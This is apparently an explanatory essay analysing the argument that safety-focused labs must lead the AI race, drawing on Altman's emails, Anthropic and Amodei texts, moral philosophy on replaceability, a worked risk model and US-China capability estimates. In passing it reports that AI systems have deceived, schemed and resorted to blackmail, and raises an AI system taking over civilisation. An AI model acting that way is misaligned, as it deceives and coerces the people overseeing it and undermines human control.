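# The argument that responsible developers must lead because the AI race is happening anyway

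## What does the argument say, and who has made it?

Some of the people who build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) think it could end in catastrophe. They tend to justify building it by arguing that somebody will build it whatever they do, so it had better be somebody careful. Sam Altman made this argument to Elon Musk in a 2015 email, months before they and others founded OpenAI. Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI staff, gives it as a large part of the reason the company exists. The feared builder is a rival company in early versions of the argument and usually the Chinese state in later ones.

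A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. In February 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the interviewer Jordan Schneider that three to five American companies could make models at or near the frontier, and that one Chinese company, DeepSeek, had now joined them. To train a model, a lab runs a learning procedure over an enormous amount of data on many thousands of specialised chips, whose computing power the industry calls "compute". Amodei and his colleagues were among the first to document scaling laws, which describe how a model improves by a fairly predictable amount as a lab adds compute and data. If progress comes mostly from scale, anyone with enough money and chips can make progress, and one company's refusal to train such models would not stop it.

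Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives a technical reason and a social one for the staff of such a company to fear its product. The technical reason is that nobody knows how to train a very powerful system to behave well reliably, and people checking a system smarter than themselves would be like chess novices trying to spot a grandmaster's bad moves. The social reason is that fast progress would disrupt employment, economies and the balance of power between states, and under that strain companies or governments might deploy systems they had no good grounds to trust.

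In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asked readers to imagine that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" appears in about 2027, with 50 million inhabitants, each more capable than any Nobel laureate. The country might have aims of its own, it might obey anyone, including a terrorist who wants a biological weapon, or a government or company might own it and use it to seize power. Amodei calls the risk that AI will turn on people real and points out that AI systems have already deceived, schemed and resorted to blackmail, but he doesn't think it is inevitable and is rather scornful of those who do. The argument comes mostly from lab safety insiders like him, people who work or have worked at a leading AI company and believe that advanced AI could be catastrophic.

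The word "race" covers two contests. In the firm race, companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete to have the best model. In the country race, the United States and China compete for the economic and military power that AI may bring. Amodei told Schneider that he treats them differently because one government can pass a law that binds OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI and Anthropic, and each company then knows that the others must take the same precautions. No authority can bind the United States and China in this way, and he described their relations as a "Hobbesian international anarchy". It is therefore consistent to think that the firm race is controllable and the country race is not, which is roughly Amodei's view.

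### Four premises

Nobody published the argument in numbered form. The following is a reconstruction from emails, essays and company statements.

- (P1) Somebody will build powerful AI soon, whatever we do.
- (P2) Those who would otherwise lead are more dangerous than we are.
- (P3) Being in front lets a careful actor make the outcome better.
- (P4) Our taking part does not itself make things much worse.

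The conclusion is that careful actors ought to lead.

Amodei's term "powerful AI" means a system that outperforms Nobel laureates in most fields, works on its own for days or weeks at a time, and runs in millions of copies. The meaning of "we" changes from text to text. In 2015 it is a handful of founders, in 2023 a company, and by 2026 the world's democracies. A premise can hold for one of these groups and fail for another. For example, OpenAI and Google would carry on if Anthropic closed, but if the whole American industry closed, whether powerful AI was still built would depend on how far Chinese developers could get without it.

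P1 describes an exogenous race, one whose existence and speed do not depend on what the actor does. A race is endogenous if its existence or speed depends partly on what the actor does. Joining a race can do harm even if somebody would have built the technology anyway. Suppose that other developers would have reached powerful AI in 2040, and that a careful lab, by joining, brings the date forward to 2030. The world then has ten fewer years to prepare. P4 has to rule out this harm, as well as a simpler one in which the careful lab speeds nobody up but its own model is the one that goes wrong.

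The argument's conclusion has a weaker and a stronger version. On the weaker version, a careful person does nothing wrong by founding or joining a frontier lab. On the stronger version, careful actors have a duty to be in front. A lab that only wants advanced models to study can stay a step behind the leader, but a duty to lead would rule that out.

### Someone other than Google

The shortest version of the argument is an email Altman sent Musk on 25 May 2015, when Altman ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. It came out in Musk's lawsuit against Altman, and the text is in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. Altman wrote that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was "going to happen anyway", it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator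 start a "Manhattan Project for AI", with some sort of nonprofit so that the technology would belong to the world, start-up-like pay for the staff if it worked, and aggressive support for all regulation. Musk replied the same evening, "Probably worth a conversation." OpenAI followed about six months later, as Tom's Hardware notes.

P1 appears almost word for word. P2 appears only as a preference, since Altman did not explain what was wrong with Google. Musk gave a reason much later. Fortune (2026) reported that he told the jury at the 2026 trial that he and Altman had wanted to keep AI "from the bad guys", and that Google's co-founder Larry Page had called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life-forms. This is a litigant's memory of a conversation from a decade earlier, so it deserves some caution, though the emails of the time do show a fear of Google. P3 appears as a claim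 about ownership, that whoever gets there first decides whom the technology belongs to. P4 is absent, as neither man asked in that exchange whether a second well-funded lab might make Google hurry.

P2 ranks actors by how dangerous they are. By September 2017, two years into the project, OpenAI's founders were applying it to one another and could not agree that their own side was safe. Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that OpenAI's purpose was to make the future good and to avoid a dictatorship based on AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities). They shared Musk's worry that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, could create such a dictatorship. But they told Musk that the proposed company structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and they told Altman that they had not been able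 to fully trust his judgement. Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding the project unless they committed to stay.

### The 2023 version: a lab to study the danger

In March 2023, Anthropic wrote that a major reason it exists is that safety research has to use frontier models. Its statement contains very little about beating other developers. Anthropic gave several reasons for needing frontier models. The most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model learns partly from AI feedback that follows a written set of principles. Researchers also need to see how safety methods change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models is likely to produce convincing evidence of it. Paying for access to another company's model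 would not be enough, because researchers need a model in-house to study its inner workings or retrain it.

This is a modest form of P3. Being near the front helps because the systems to be studied are there, but it does not follow that the careful lab has to be first. Anthropic's conduct at the time fitted this modest reading. The company trained the first version of its Claude model in the spring of 2022, chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, and began to deploy it once the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had narrowed. It also left most of its capabilities research unpublished to avoid speeding up the field.

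Anthropic treated P4 as an open problem in 2023 and called the choice a balancing act. It wrote that safety-minded research might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, and that the company had to make every effort to avoid this. But it also wrote that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers working on systems far behind the frontier.

Two other passages look surprising given what came later. Anthropic wrote that it "might prefer" slower progress, with the transition to powerful AI taking "centuries rather than years or decades", but that it had to prepare for the outcomes it expected. It also wrote that if nobody could make very advanced AI safe, its job would be to sound the alarm so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI. In a slightly less pessimistic case, it might support halting AI progress while safety research caught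 up. In this text, P1 is therefore a forecast that good enough evidence of danger might overturn. Anthropic mentioned races between corporations or nations as a hazard that could lead people to deploy untrustworthy systems, but did not mention China.

### China enters the argument

In 2024, the argument came to focus on the race between countries. That June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, published a long series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. He argued that superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, would give the state that held it an overwhelming military edge. He also argued that the United States had to keep a healthy lead over China, partly to leave room for safety. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* followed in October. It was mostly about AI's benefits for medicine, economic growth and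 peace, but by his later account it also discussed how authoritarian governments might use powerful AI to watch and repress their citizens in ways that would be extremely hard to reverse.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to some American ones at a lower cost, and shares in the chip maker Nvidia fell by about 17 percent. Some observers concluded that American limits on chip exports to China had failed. Amodei disagreed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, arguing that well-enforced controls would decide whether the world became bipolar or unipolar. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things to take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and most likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027. Several American companies would have the chips. If China got them too, the world would be bipolar, and China could take a commanding lead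 "not just for AI but for everything" by putting more talent and capital into military uses. If China did not get them, the world would be unipolar, at least for a while, and the American lead might then become durable because AI can help to build better AI.

Amodei added that he did not want to deny China the medical and scientific benefits of AI, only military dominance. He also wrote that companies in democracies "must have better models than those in China" if the democracies are to prevail. That is stronger than anything in the 2023 text, which required only that the careful lab be close enough to the frontier to study it. 404 Media objected at the time that an American AI dystopia and a Chinese one are not the only choices. This is an objection to P1, which Amodei takes for granted, since somebody builds the AI on schedule in both of the futures he describes.

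A few days later, Schneider asked Amodei how he had come to this view, when he and others in AI safety had warned about racing for years. Amodei answered that if the United States were two years ahead, it could spend six months making its systems safe and still be eighteen months ahead. If the two countries were level, he said, neither would have time to spare for this, and each would have to worry both that the other's systems were unsafe and that the other would dominate it. This is a new form of P3, in which the lead provides time for safety work.

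He acknowledged that the more a country accelerates to widen its lead, the less time it has to be careful. Export controls appealed to him because they widen the lead by holding the rival back. He said that the plan "may be futile". He also said that really compelling evidence of danger to every country might change the situation, and that those who want a pause should make producing it their first task.

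Amodei told Schneider that he had long thought it very important to keep the United States ahead, and that "this is just the first time I'm talking about it". If so, the apparent shift between 2023 and 2025, from wanting to study AI to wanting to beat China, was at least partly a change in what he chose to argue in public. Nobody outside the lab can check this account. If it is true, he did not invent a Chinese threat when one became convenient, but the lab's 2023 statement left out a consideration that its chief executive already thought very important.

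### The 2026 texts

*The Adolescence of Technology* has the fullest defence of P1. The idea of stopping AI, or even of slowing it substantially, is "fundamentally untenable", Amodei wrote. The recipe is simple, little more than the right data and a great deal of computation. If one company holds back, others will build the technology "nearly as fast". If every company in the democracies held back, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would keep going. The technology is too valuable for anyone to talk them out of it, and there is no means of enforcement. (He returned to the subject of slowing in September, in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*.)

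His version of P2 is more careful than the slogan. It compares the actors who might use AI to seize power, and he treats none of them as safe. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) first, because China combines skill in AI, an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies that are competitive in AI are second, because their governments might turn the same tools on their own people. Non-democratic countries that host large data centres are third. AI companies are fourth, which he finds "somewhat awkward to say" as the head of one.

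For P3, Amodei returned to the buffer, proposing to deny the autocracies chips for a few years and use the time gained to build more carefully. But the buffer is a country's lead, and companies would have to use it. If Anthropic stopped for six months to make a model safe, China might still be well behind, but OpenAI or Google might not be. A lead over China therefore doesn't lead to more caution unless something also restrains the race between companies. Amodei recognizes this and proposes a common legal framework for companies within the democracies. He also reports that American policymakers have largely rejected both the chip controls and the regulation, so by his own account, the conditions under which a lead would improve safety were mostly missing in January 2026.

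P4 gets very little space. It rests mostly on the phrase "nearly as fast", which implies that each extra lab speeds things up a bit. In the same essay, Amodei reported that AI was by then writing much of Anthropic's code and was "already substantially accelerating" the company's work on its next models, which a defender of P4 would need to explain.

The argument's best-known sentence appeared the same month in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character and values the company wants its model to have. Anthropic calls its position peculiar because it is developing a technology that it thinks might be among the most dangerous in history. It describes this as a calculated bet that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. Business Today (2026) reported this conditional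 as a belief that powerful AI is coming regardless, which makes it "essential" for careful developers to stay at the frontier. The paraphrase is not far from what Anthropic's leaders believe, given what Amodei published that January. But it presents a bet as a necessity and leaves out that the bet fails if powerful AI is not coming regardless.

Later in the same document, Anthropic wrote that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably be developing AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. It described its strategy as a bet that it is better to take part in AI development and try to shape it than to abstain, and it accepted full responsibility for what it does in a non-ideal world.

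### Who, exactly, must lead?

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026, has the strongest wording of any of these texts. It begins, "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment." The paper describes two possible worlds in 2028.

In one world, American policymakers have closed the loopholes in the chip controls and have stopped Chinese labs from training their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice known as distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the gap is growing. The democracies have time to set rules, and Washington has leverage to bring Beijing into talks on AI governance. In the other world, policymakers have not acted. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and because China has been quicker to put them to use, the military balance shifts in its favor. Cheap Chinese systems spread through poorer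 markets. The paper also gives a safety argument for the first world. When labs are closely matched, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

In this paper, Anthropic prefers to describe an ongoing contest for advantage rather than a "race", because "race" suggests a finish line after which somebody has won. It still calls the contest "in large part a race for compute". The distinction matters for P3 because a leader can't wait to cross a finish line and then be careful if there isn't one. It has to decide when it is far enough ahead to start using its buffer, and Anthropic doesn't say when that would be.

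ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses Anthropic of treating its views on China as doctrine and refusing to consider contrary evidence. This is somewhat unfair, because Anthropic does address the objections that export controls will spur China's own chip industry and that scarcity will push Chinese labs to innovate, and it gives reasons for rejecting both. But it does not offer a third scenario in which the two countries agree to slow down.

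Only the DeepSeek post and the 2028 paper use the word "must", and they apply it to companies in democracies as a group, or to the democracies themselves. The 2023 statement and the constitution make the weaker claim that a careful lab may take part and does more good at the frontier than away from it. Altman's email falls between these positions. He wanted somebody other than Google to be first and thought that this would be good, but did not say that anyone was obliged to bring it about. None of these texts says outright that Anthropic has a duty to be ahead of OpenAI.

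"The democracies must lead" supports "this company must lead" only if the democracies would fall behind, or would lead much less safely, without this company. The claim that they would fall behind is hard to reconcile with P1 as Amodei defends it, because if others would build the technology nearly as fast, America's lead over China hardly depends on whether Anthropic exists. The country race may give the United States a reason to stay ahead, but it gives any one American lab little reason to lead. An individual lab has to rely on the older argument from the firm race, that the other people at the frontier would be less careful.

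## When would a race that cannot be stopped create a duty to lead?

Even if P1 is true, and somebody will build powerful AI soon whatever a given lab does, it doesn't follow that the lab ought to build it too. A burglar who learns that another gang will rob a house tonight anyway has no duty to rob it himself, though he may have an excuse. The argument needs a further premise to show that the lab should be the one to build powerful AI. Philosophers have argued about such premises since the 1970s, often using weapons research as the example.

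### Somebody else would do it

Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would do the same thing if the actor did not. *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), by 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, illustrates a legitimate use of the idea with a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. The difference she makes is smaller than the 100 lives she saves directly, because another surgeon would probably have taken the job if she hadn't. The same reasoning seems to apply to harm. 80,000 Hours had promoted the idea in its early days, but in this article it warned that people were using it to ignore the direct harm of jobs they wanted for other reasons.

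The classic treatment is Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). Glover imagines a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but he says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he turns it down. Glover points out that the same argument would excuse a hired killer or the supervisor of a gas chamber, since somebody is always willing to do those jobs. Yet people who judge acts by their consequences find it hard to say what is wrong with the argument. Kagan (2011) explains in *Do I Make a Difference?* that consequentialism condemns an act only when the act makes a difference, and here it makes none.

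Glover finds little force in the popular reply that asks what would happen if everybody did the same. An honest description of the scientist's act includes the fact that an equally qualified replacement is waiting. If every scientist in that position took the job, there would be just as many weapons scientists as before. Versions of the test that ignore what other people will do can lead to terrible decisions. For example, a state in a balance of terror might disarm alone because it would be good if every state disarmed, and then be destroyed.

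Glover prefers to look for side effects. The scientist could do useful research instead, which the rival candidates might never have done. Refusing on principle slightly lowers the standing of weapons research and lets him campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job intending to work slowly, he has to deceive his employers every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life. Glover also describes "spirals", in which the number of people doing something affects how many others do it, as in a run on a currency.

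These side effects don't always justify refusing the job. Glover allows that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be justified in taking it, whereas a refusal by somebody like Bertrand Russell could matter a great deal. The founders of frontier labs are much closer to Russell than to the obscure scientist. Investors, engineers and governments notice when well-known safety researchers start a company, so these founders can't easily claim that their choices make no difference.

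Even when the excuse works, it gives no reason to take the job. If the replacement would do the same work at the same speed, accepting and refusing have the same result, so a consequentialist has no reason to prefer either. An argument for accepting must add that the replacement would be worse. The philosopher William MacAskill adds this premise in a paper on careers, *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013). According to a critic writing for Oxford's Uehiro Centre, he argues that somebody will take the Wall Street job anyway, so it is better for an altruist to take it and give away much of the salary. The careful lab makes the same argument, with safety research in place of donations.

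The same critic thinks everyone in mortgage securitisation would have to give away more than they had ever earned to undo the harm they caused. The benefits of a harmful job have to be compared with the harm, and the altruist's good intentions don't settle which is greater. MacAskill later took a more cautious view in *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* (2017), where he held that in the vast majority of cases it is a mistake to take a job that directly does significant harm, even if the benefits seem greater.

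### George and the weapons laboratory

The best-known case in which the replacement is worse comes from Bernard Williams's *Against Utilitarianism*. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. His health is poor, he can't find work, and the strain is hurting his small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that does research on chemical warfare. George opposes chemical warfare, but the older man answers that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that the job will go to someone without his scruples, who will probably push the research with greater zeal.

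George's case is a small-scale version of P1 and P2. Williams writes that a utilitarian will conclude that George should take the job, and will think this obvious. Williams doubts that it could be the right answer at all. He argues that utilitarians leave out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for our own actions, rather than for what other people do. He connects this idea with integrity, which in his sense depends on a person's deepest commitments. He also doubts that side effects of the kind Glover discusses can change the utilitarian conclusion, because George is not a public figure and few people would follow his example.

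In his 1975 reply to Williams, Glover calls the view behind a refusal the Solzhenitsyn principle, after a line in Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture about letting the lie come into the world, but not through oneself. Glover objects that a man who keeps his hands clean may be leaving other people to suffer the consequences. Williams had anticipated a charge of squeamishness and answered that it persuades only those who already view their own moral feelings as utilitarians would. But Glover thinks a person can find that a strong feeling conflicts with his other beliefs and set it aside without losing his integrity, as an atheist may ignore the guilt he still feels about missing church. The principle also assumes that doing harm is worse than allowing it, which Glover doubts. He also notes that we can admire people who refuse without thinking that they were right to.

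A duty to lead depends on taking Glover's side in this dispute almost completely. If our own actions have special moral weight, a lab that builds a dangerous system is responsible for it even if a worse lab would have built one too. George might then be excused for taking the job, but it is hard to see how anyone could blame him for refusing. Anthropic accepts full responsibility for what it does, so it doesn't seem to rely wholly on Glover's side.

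George also differs from the founders of a lab in two ways that weaken their case. First, he fills a vacancy, so the zealous chemist doesn't get the job if he takes it. When researchers found a new AI company, nobody at Google or OpenAI stands down. The argument from replaceability therefore applies much better to an engineer considering an offer from an existing lab than to the people who start one. Second, George does good by making the laboratory less effective than his replacement would have, which delays the weapons. A careful lab that has to lead can't do this, because it has to work at least as fast as the competitors it fears.

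### What the labs do together

Several labs can each give the same excuse, and each can be telling the truth about the others. Derek Parfit discussed a similar case in which two men shoot a victim at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither man made things worse for the victim, because the other's shot would have killed him anyway. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argued that we should judge such acts by what the men do together. He later decided that this was a mistake. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he held that the two men together acted wrongly but that, judged by all the facts, neither did so individually. Blame is a separate matter and depends on what each man intended and had reason to believe.

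Parfit then changes the example so that each man shoots only because he believes the other is about to. If each is certain of this, neither expects to shorten the victim's life, and a consequentialist may be unable to say that either acts wrongly. But if the men agreed beforehand that both would shoot, each did act wrongly, because by agreeing he made it likely that the other would fire. Something similar can happen among labs even if they don't collude. If each lab's decision to build makes the others more likely to build, none of them can treat the others' plans as something it had no part in causing. The excuse is therefore much stronger in an exogenous race than in an endogenous one.

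Parfit also imagines people standing on a map where higher ground means a better outcome, and asks what happens if one of them moves alone. A lab considering leaving the race could be in any of three places on that map.

- On a slope, leaving alone would make the outcome better, and the lab should leave.
- In a flat valley, leaving alone would change nothing, although it would be better if everybody left.
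- On a lower peak, leaving alone would make the outcome worse, although it would still be better if everybody left.

Parfit thinks that a person in the flat valley ought to aim for the better outcome if there is the slightest chance that enough others will do the same, because trying can't do any harm there. So if it made no difference whether a lab raced, the lab should stop. Parfit adds that even a small wasted cost turns a flat valley into a lower peak. Leaving the race would cost a lab's owners a lot of money, but that is a poor reason to build something that they think might be catastrophic. Careful labs therefore have a duty to lead only if they are on a lower peak where their leaving would put somebody worse in front.

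An ordinary employee may object that his own contribution is too small to count either way. In a story by Glover, a hundred armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch, a plate of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate, so no villager loses a noticeable amount to any one thief. The villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that when harm is a matter of degree, each person has done a fraction of it. *Making No Difference* (2019), a set of class notes from Pomona College, includes a student's reply that the fraction may still be tiny, like one driver's share of the smog in Los Angeles.

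Parfit's answer is to count the people affected. In his case of the Harmless Torturers, which McMahan (2021) restates, each of a thousand people presses a button that gives an imperceptible electric shock to each of a thousand victims. If we ignore imperceptible effects, nobody has done anything wrong, which Parfit calls absurd. Even Shrader-Frechette (1987), who finds his three main arguments highly questionable, accepts his conclusion that we shouldn't ignore such effects. If an AI engineer's work raised the chance of human extinction by one in 100,000, that would mean about 80,000 expected deaths in a population of eight billion. Safety work that lowered the chance by the same amount would prevent as many, so the small size of one person's effect is not an argument for or against doing the work.

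### When does entry lower the risk?

Whether a lab is on a lower peak depends on four quantities.

- d_o is the risk of disaster if a careless actor is first.
- d_r is the risk of disaster if the careful lab is first.
- s is the chance that the lab's entry puts it first, where a careless actor would otherwise have been.
- a is the risk that entry adds by speeding everyone up.

If the careful lab stays out, the risk is d_o. If it enters, it comes first with probability s and the careless actor comes first with probability 1 − s, so the risk is s·d_r + (1 − s)·d_o + a. This is the same as d_o − s(d_o − d_r) + a. Entry therefore lowers the risk only if

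s(d_o − d_r) > a.

The left side is the benefit, the chance of taking first place from a careless developer multiplied by how much safer that would be. The right side is the harm. P2 amounts to the claim that d_o is larger than d_r, P3 requires s to be well above zero, and P4 requires a to be small. How much past entrants sped things up is an empirical question. Taking first place from an equally careful lab doesn't count towards s, so a second careful lab has a weaker case than the first did, and a third has a weaker case still, though each may speed things up just as much.

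P1 is harder to see in this inequality because the inequality takes it for granted. To relax that assumption, let h be the chance that all the leading developers stop together, and let d_H be the risk that remains if they do. A halt wouldn't be perfectly safe, because somebody might cheat or it might break down. Entry may lower h to some smaller value h′, since a new lab is one more party that has to agree, with its own investors and staff who would lose by stopping. Entry now lowers the total risk only if

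(1 − h′)[s(d_o − d_r) − a] > (h − h′)(d_o − d_H).

The right side is the cost of making a halt less likely.

The following numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities. Let d_o be 0.30, s be 0.4, a be 0.02 and d_H be 0.05, and suppose entry cuts the chance of a halt from 0.10 to 0.05. The table gives the result for two values of d_r.

| | Chance of a joint halt | Risk if the race goes on | Total risk |
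|---|---|---|---|
| The lab stays out | 10% | 30% | 27.5% |
| The lab enters, d_r = 0.20 | 5% | 28% | about 26.9% |
| The lab enters, d_r = 0.28 | 5% | 31.2% | about 29.9% |

With d_r at 0.20, entry lowers the total risk by only about two thirds of a percentage point. That gain would disappear if entry added 2.7 points of risk through speed instead of 2, or if it cut the chance of a halt to 2% instead of 5%. With d_r at 0.28, entry raises the total risk by more than two points. The break-even value is about 0.217, so the careful lab has to remove more than a quarter of the careless actor's risk before its entry reduces the total.

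If the chance of a halt is zero with or without the lab, which is P1 at full strength, and d_r is 0.28, entry still raises the risk from 30% to 31.2%. So someone can believe that the race is real and unstoppable and still think that the careful lab should stay out. If a halt is possible but d_r is 0.10, entry lowers the total risk to about 23%, even though it halves the chance of a halt. Arguments about careful labs tend to focus on whether the race is real, but a lot also depends on how much safer the careful lab is.

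### How much safer is the careful lab?

Halt advocates, who want an enforced international stop to the development of superintelligence, mostly think a careful lab is hardly safer than a reckless one. Their reason is close to a technical worry that Anthropic itself had in 2023. Care helps people avoid mistakes they know how to avoid, but if the method for controlling a superintelligence doesn't exist yet, a careful lab doesn't have it either. In an analysis of the race argument for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz quotes a critic who calls the contest a "suicide race", because both sides lose massively if either finishes.

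Suppose such a person puts d_o at 0.95 and d_r at 0.94, and keeps the other illustrative numbers. The total risk is 86% if the careful lab stays out and about 92% if it enters. Most of the difference comes from the lost chance of a halt, because a halt is now the only outcome in which people are likely to survive. On these numbers, a lab has very little reason to give up any chance of a halt to be first.

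A lab safety insider will say that this is far too pessimistic, because a careful lab will test more, notice warning signs that a careless one would miss, and stop when it sees them. I think this is a reasonable reply, but the lab is estimating its own d_r, which is hard to judge accurately. In 2017, OpenAI's founders couldn't even agree on how far to trust one another. Suppose ten groups consider founding a lab and each makes some error in judging how careful it would be. The groups that overrate themselves are the most likely to find that the inequality holds, so the labs that enter will tend to be less careful than their founders think.

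The inequality also compares entry only with staying out, but a duty to enter requires that the founders have no better option, such as safety research elsewhere or work towards a halt. The inequality doesn't establish that they have to be first, either. Suppose a lab never leads (s = 0) but publishes safety research that cuts everybody else's risk from 30% to 26%. With the other numbers unchanged, the total risk is about 26.9%, the same as for the lab that races and has a 40% chance of winning. If a follower also speeds the field up less than a leader does, the total risk is lower with the follower. This supports Anthropic's modest 2023 case for working near the frontier, but not a duty to lead.

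### What is a lead worth?

All of these calculations assume that the outcome depends only on who finishes first. But a careless lab's system is still dangerous if it arrives a few months after the careful lab's. Suppose the careful lab's system carries a 20% risk, the careless rival's later system carries its usual 30%, and the two risks are independent. The chance that at least one goes wrong is 44%, compared with 30% for the careless system alone. To get d_r back below d_o, the careful lab has to use its lead to prevent the later system, make it safer or protect people from it.

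The strongest form of such a lead is a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, for an advantage in technology and other things large enough to allow "complete world domination". Other writers use softer words. Amodei wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* of "robust military superiority", and Aschenbrenner of a "decisive economic and military advantage". Mateusz thinks that these come to the same thing. He separates four claims that advocates of an American race tend to run together:

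- AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage.
- It would be good for the United States to have it.
- The United States could get it soon enough to justify the cost.
- Trying to get it is the best American option, even after China and others react.

People usually argue about the last claim and assume the rest. Mateusz concentrates his doubts on the third.

Mateusz argues that being much stronger than an opponent is not enough. The United States was much stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but failed to get the political results it wanted. The people of North Sentinel, a small island in the Bay of Bengal, number at most a few hundred and have stone-age tools, yet they have violently rebuffed every attempt at contact. This second example is weaker than it looks because outsiders have little to gain from the island and haven't tried very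 hard, as he more or less concedes. But he is right that a democracy that wants its values to prevail needs to be able to impose its will without doing terrible things, and that this takes a larger advantage than winning a war does. China also has nuclear weapons, which none of those opponents had.

The size of the lead matters too. In Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen quotes the writer Dan Wang, who expects Chinese labs to follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence. Wang argues that unless the advantage is decisive at once, the United States might lose its monopoly, as it lost its monopoly on the atomic bomb. Roggeveen adds that being first to the bomb mattered enormously in the Second World War, but that it is less clear how much coming second mattered in the Cold War. Wang's argument counts strongly against relying on a lead of a few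 months if the advantage takes a few years to use.

The usual reply is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over AI research and build better successors, which then do the same. A lead of a few months might then grow until nobody could catch up. This is why Amodei thought an American lead could become durable, and the speed-up he reports at Anthropic is some evidence that the process has begun. But that speed-up doesn't show that the gap will widen, because the follower's systems will speed up its work too. Mateusz points out that nobody knows what conditions the process needs or where it would stop.

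A smaller lead would still have some value, since it might strengthen the leader's position in negotiations or let it win a war, though with heavy losses. Mateusz complains that most advocates of racing never say what the leader should do with its lead. He makes a partial exception for Amodei, who proposed that a coalition of democracies get ahead and then offer other countries a share of AI's benefits in return for their support.

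If no country can gain a decisive advantage, the country version of the argument is much less urgent, because coming second would no longer mean being ruled by whoever came first. An accident would still be a danger because, as Mateusz notes, an AI system might be able to wreck or take over civilisation even if it couldn't reliably deliver victory to the country that built it. So doubts about a decisive advantage weaken the fear of a Chinese victory much more than the fear of a careless lab.

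I haven't seen any good evidence on whether the leader would use its lead for safety work. The incentives look bad, because the leader will find it hardest to slow down when the case for leading is strongest. In Amodei's example of a two-year lead, the eighteen months left after the safety work have to be enough for whatever else the lead was for. If the prize is a decisive advantage, each month of delay puts a lot at risk, and the rival has a strong reason to catch up by theft or sabotage. Mateusz thinks a rival might even launch a pre-emptive strike if it expected to lose. If the prize is smaller, the leader can wait more easily, but it also had less reason to be in front.

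A lab could make its promise more believable by committing in advance to how large a lead it needs, how many months of that lead it will use for testing, and who outside the company will decide. Otherwise we can't treat d_r as a fixed trait of the lab, because the same lab might have a d_r of 0.20 if it stops for six months to test its system and 0.28 if it doesn't. In the worked example, that difference determines whether the lab's entry makes the world slightly safer or more dangerous.

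## How close are Chinese developers to the frontier?

In Amodei's example of a safety buffer, the United States has a two-year lead over China. Most independent estimates made in 2026 put the lead at four to nine months, and none put a Chinese model in front. P1 is about what Chinese developers would build if the Americans slowed down or stopped. The size of the lead doesn't settle whether P1 is true, since a lab that is six months behind may be almost as good as the leader or may be good at following one.

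### The measured gap

Most of the careful estimates come from three organisations. Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and reports its findings in *Open-weight models*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests on Chinese models. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro, and the later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu. The British government's AI Security Institute measures how well models carry out cyberattacks, and published its comparison in July 2026 as *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*.

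Some of these estimates compare open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, with closed ones. This is only roughly a comparison of China with America, because OpenAI and the French company Mistral have also released open-weight models, and Alibaba keeps some of its models closed. In 2026, though, the best open-weight models were Chinese.

| Source | What it compared | Measured on | Lag |
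|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data from 2023 to December 2025 | Best Chinese and best American models | General index | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight models and best models overall | General index | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models | General index | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | Nine benchmarks in five fields | 8 months |
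| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | Similar benchmarks | 6 months overall, 4 on cyber |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and closed models | Cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

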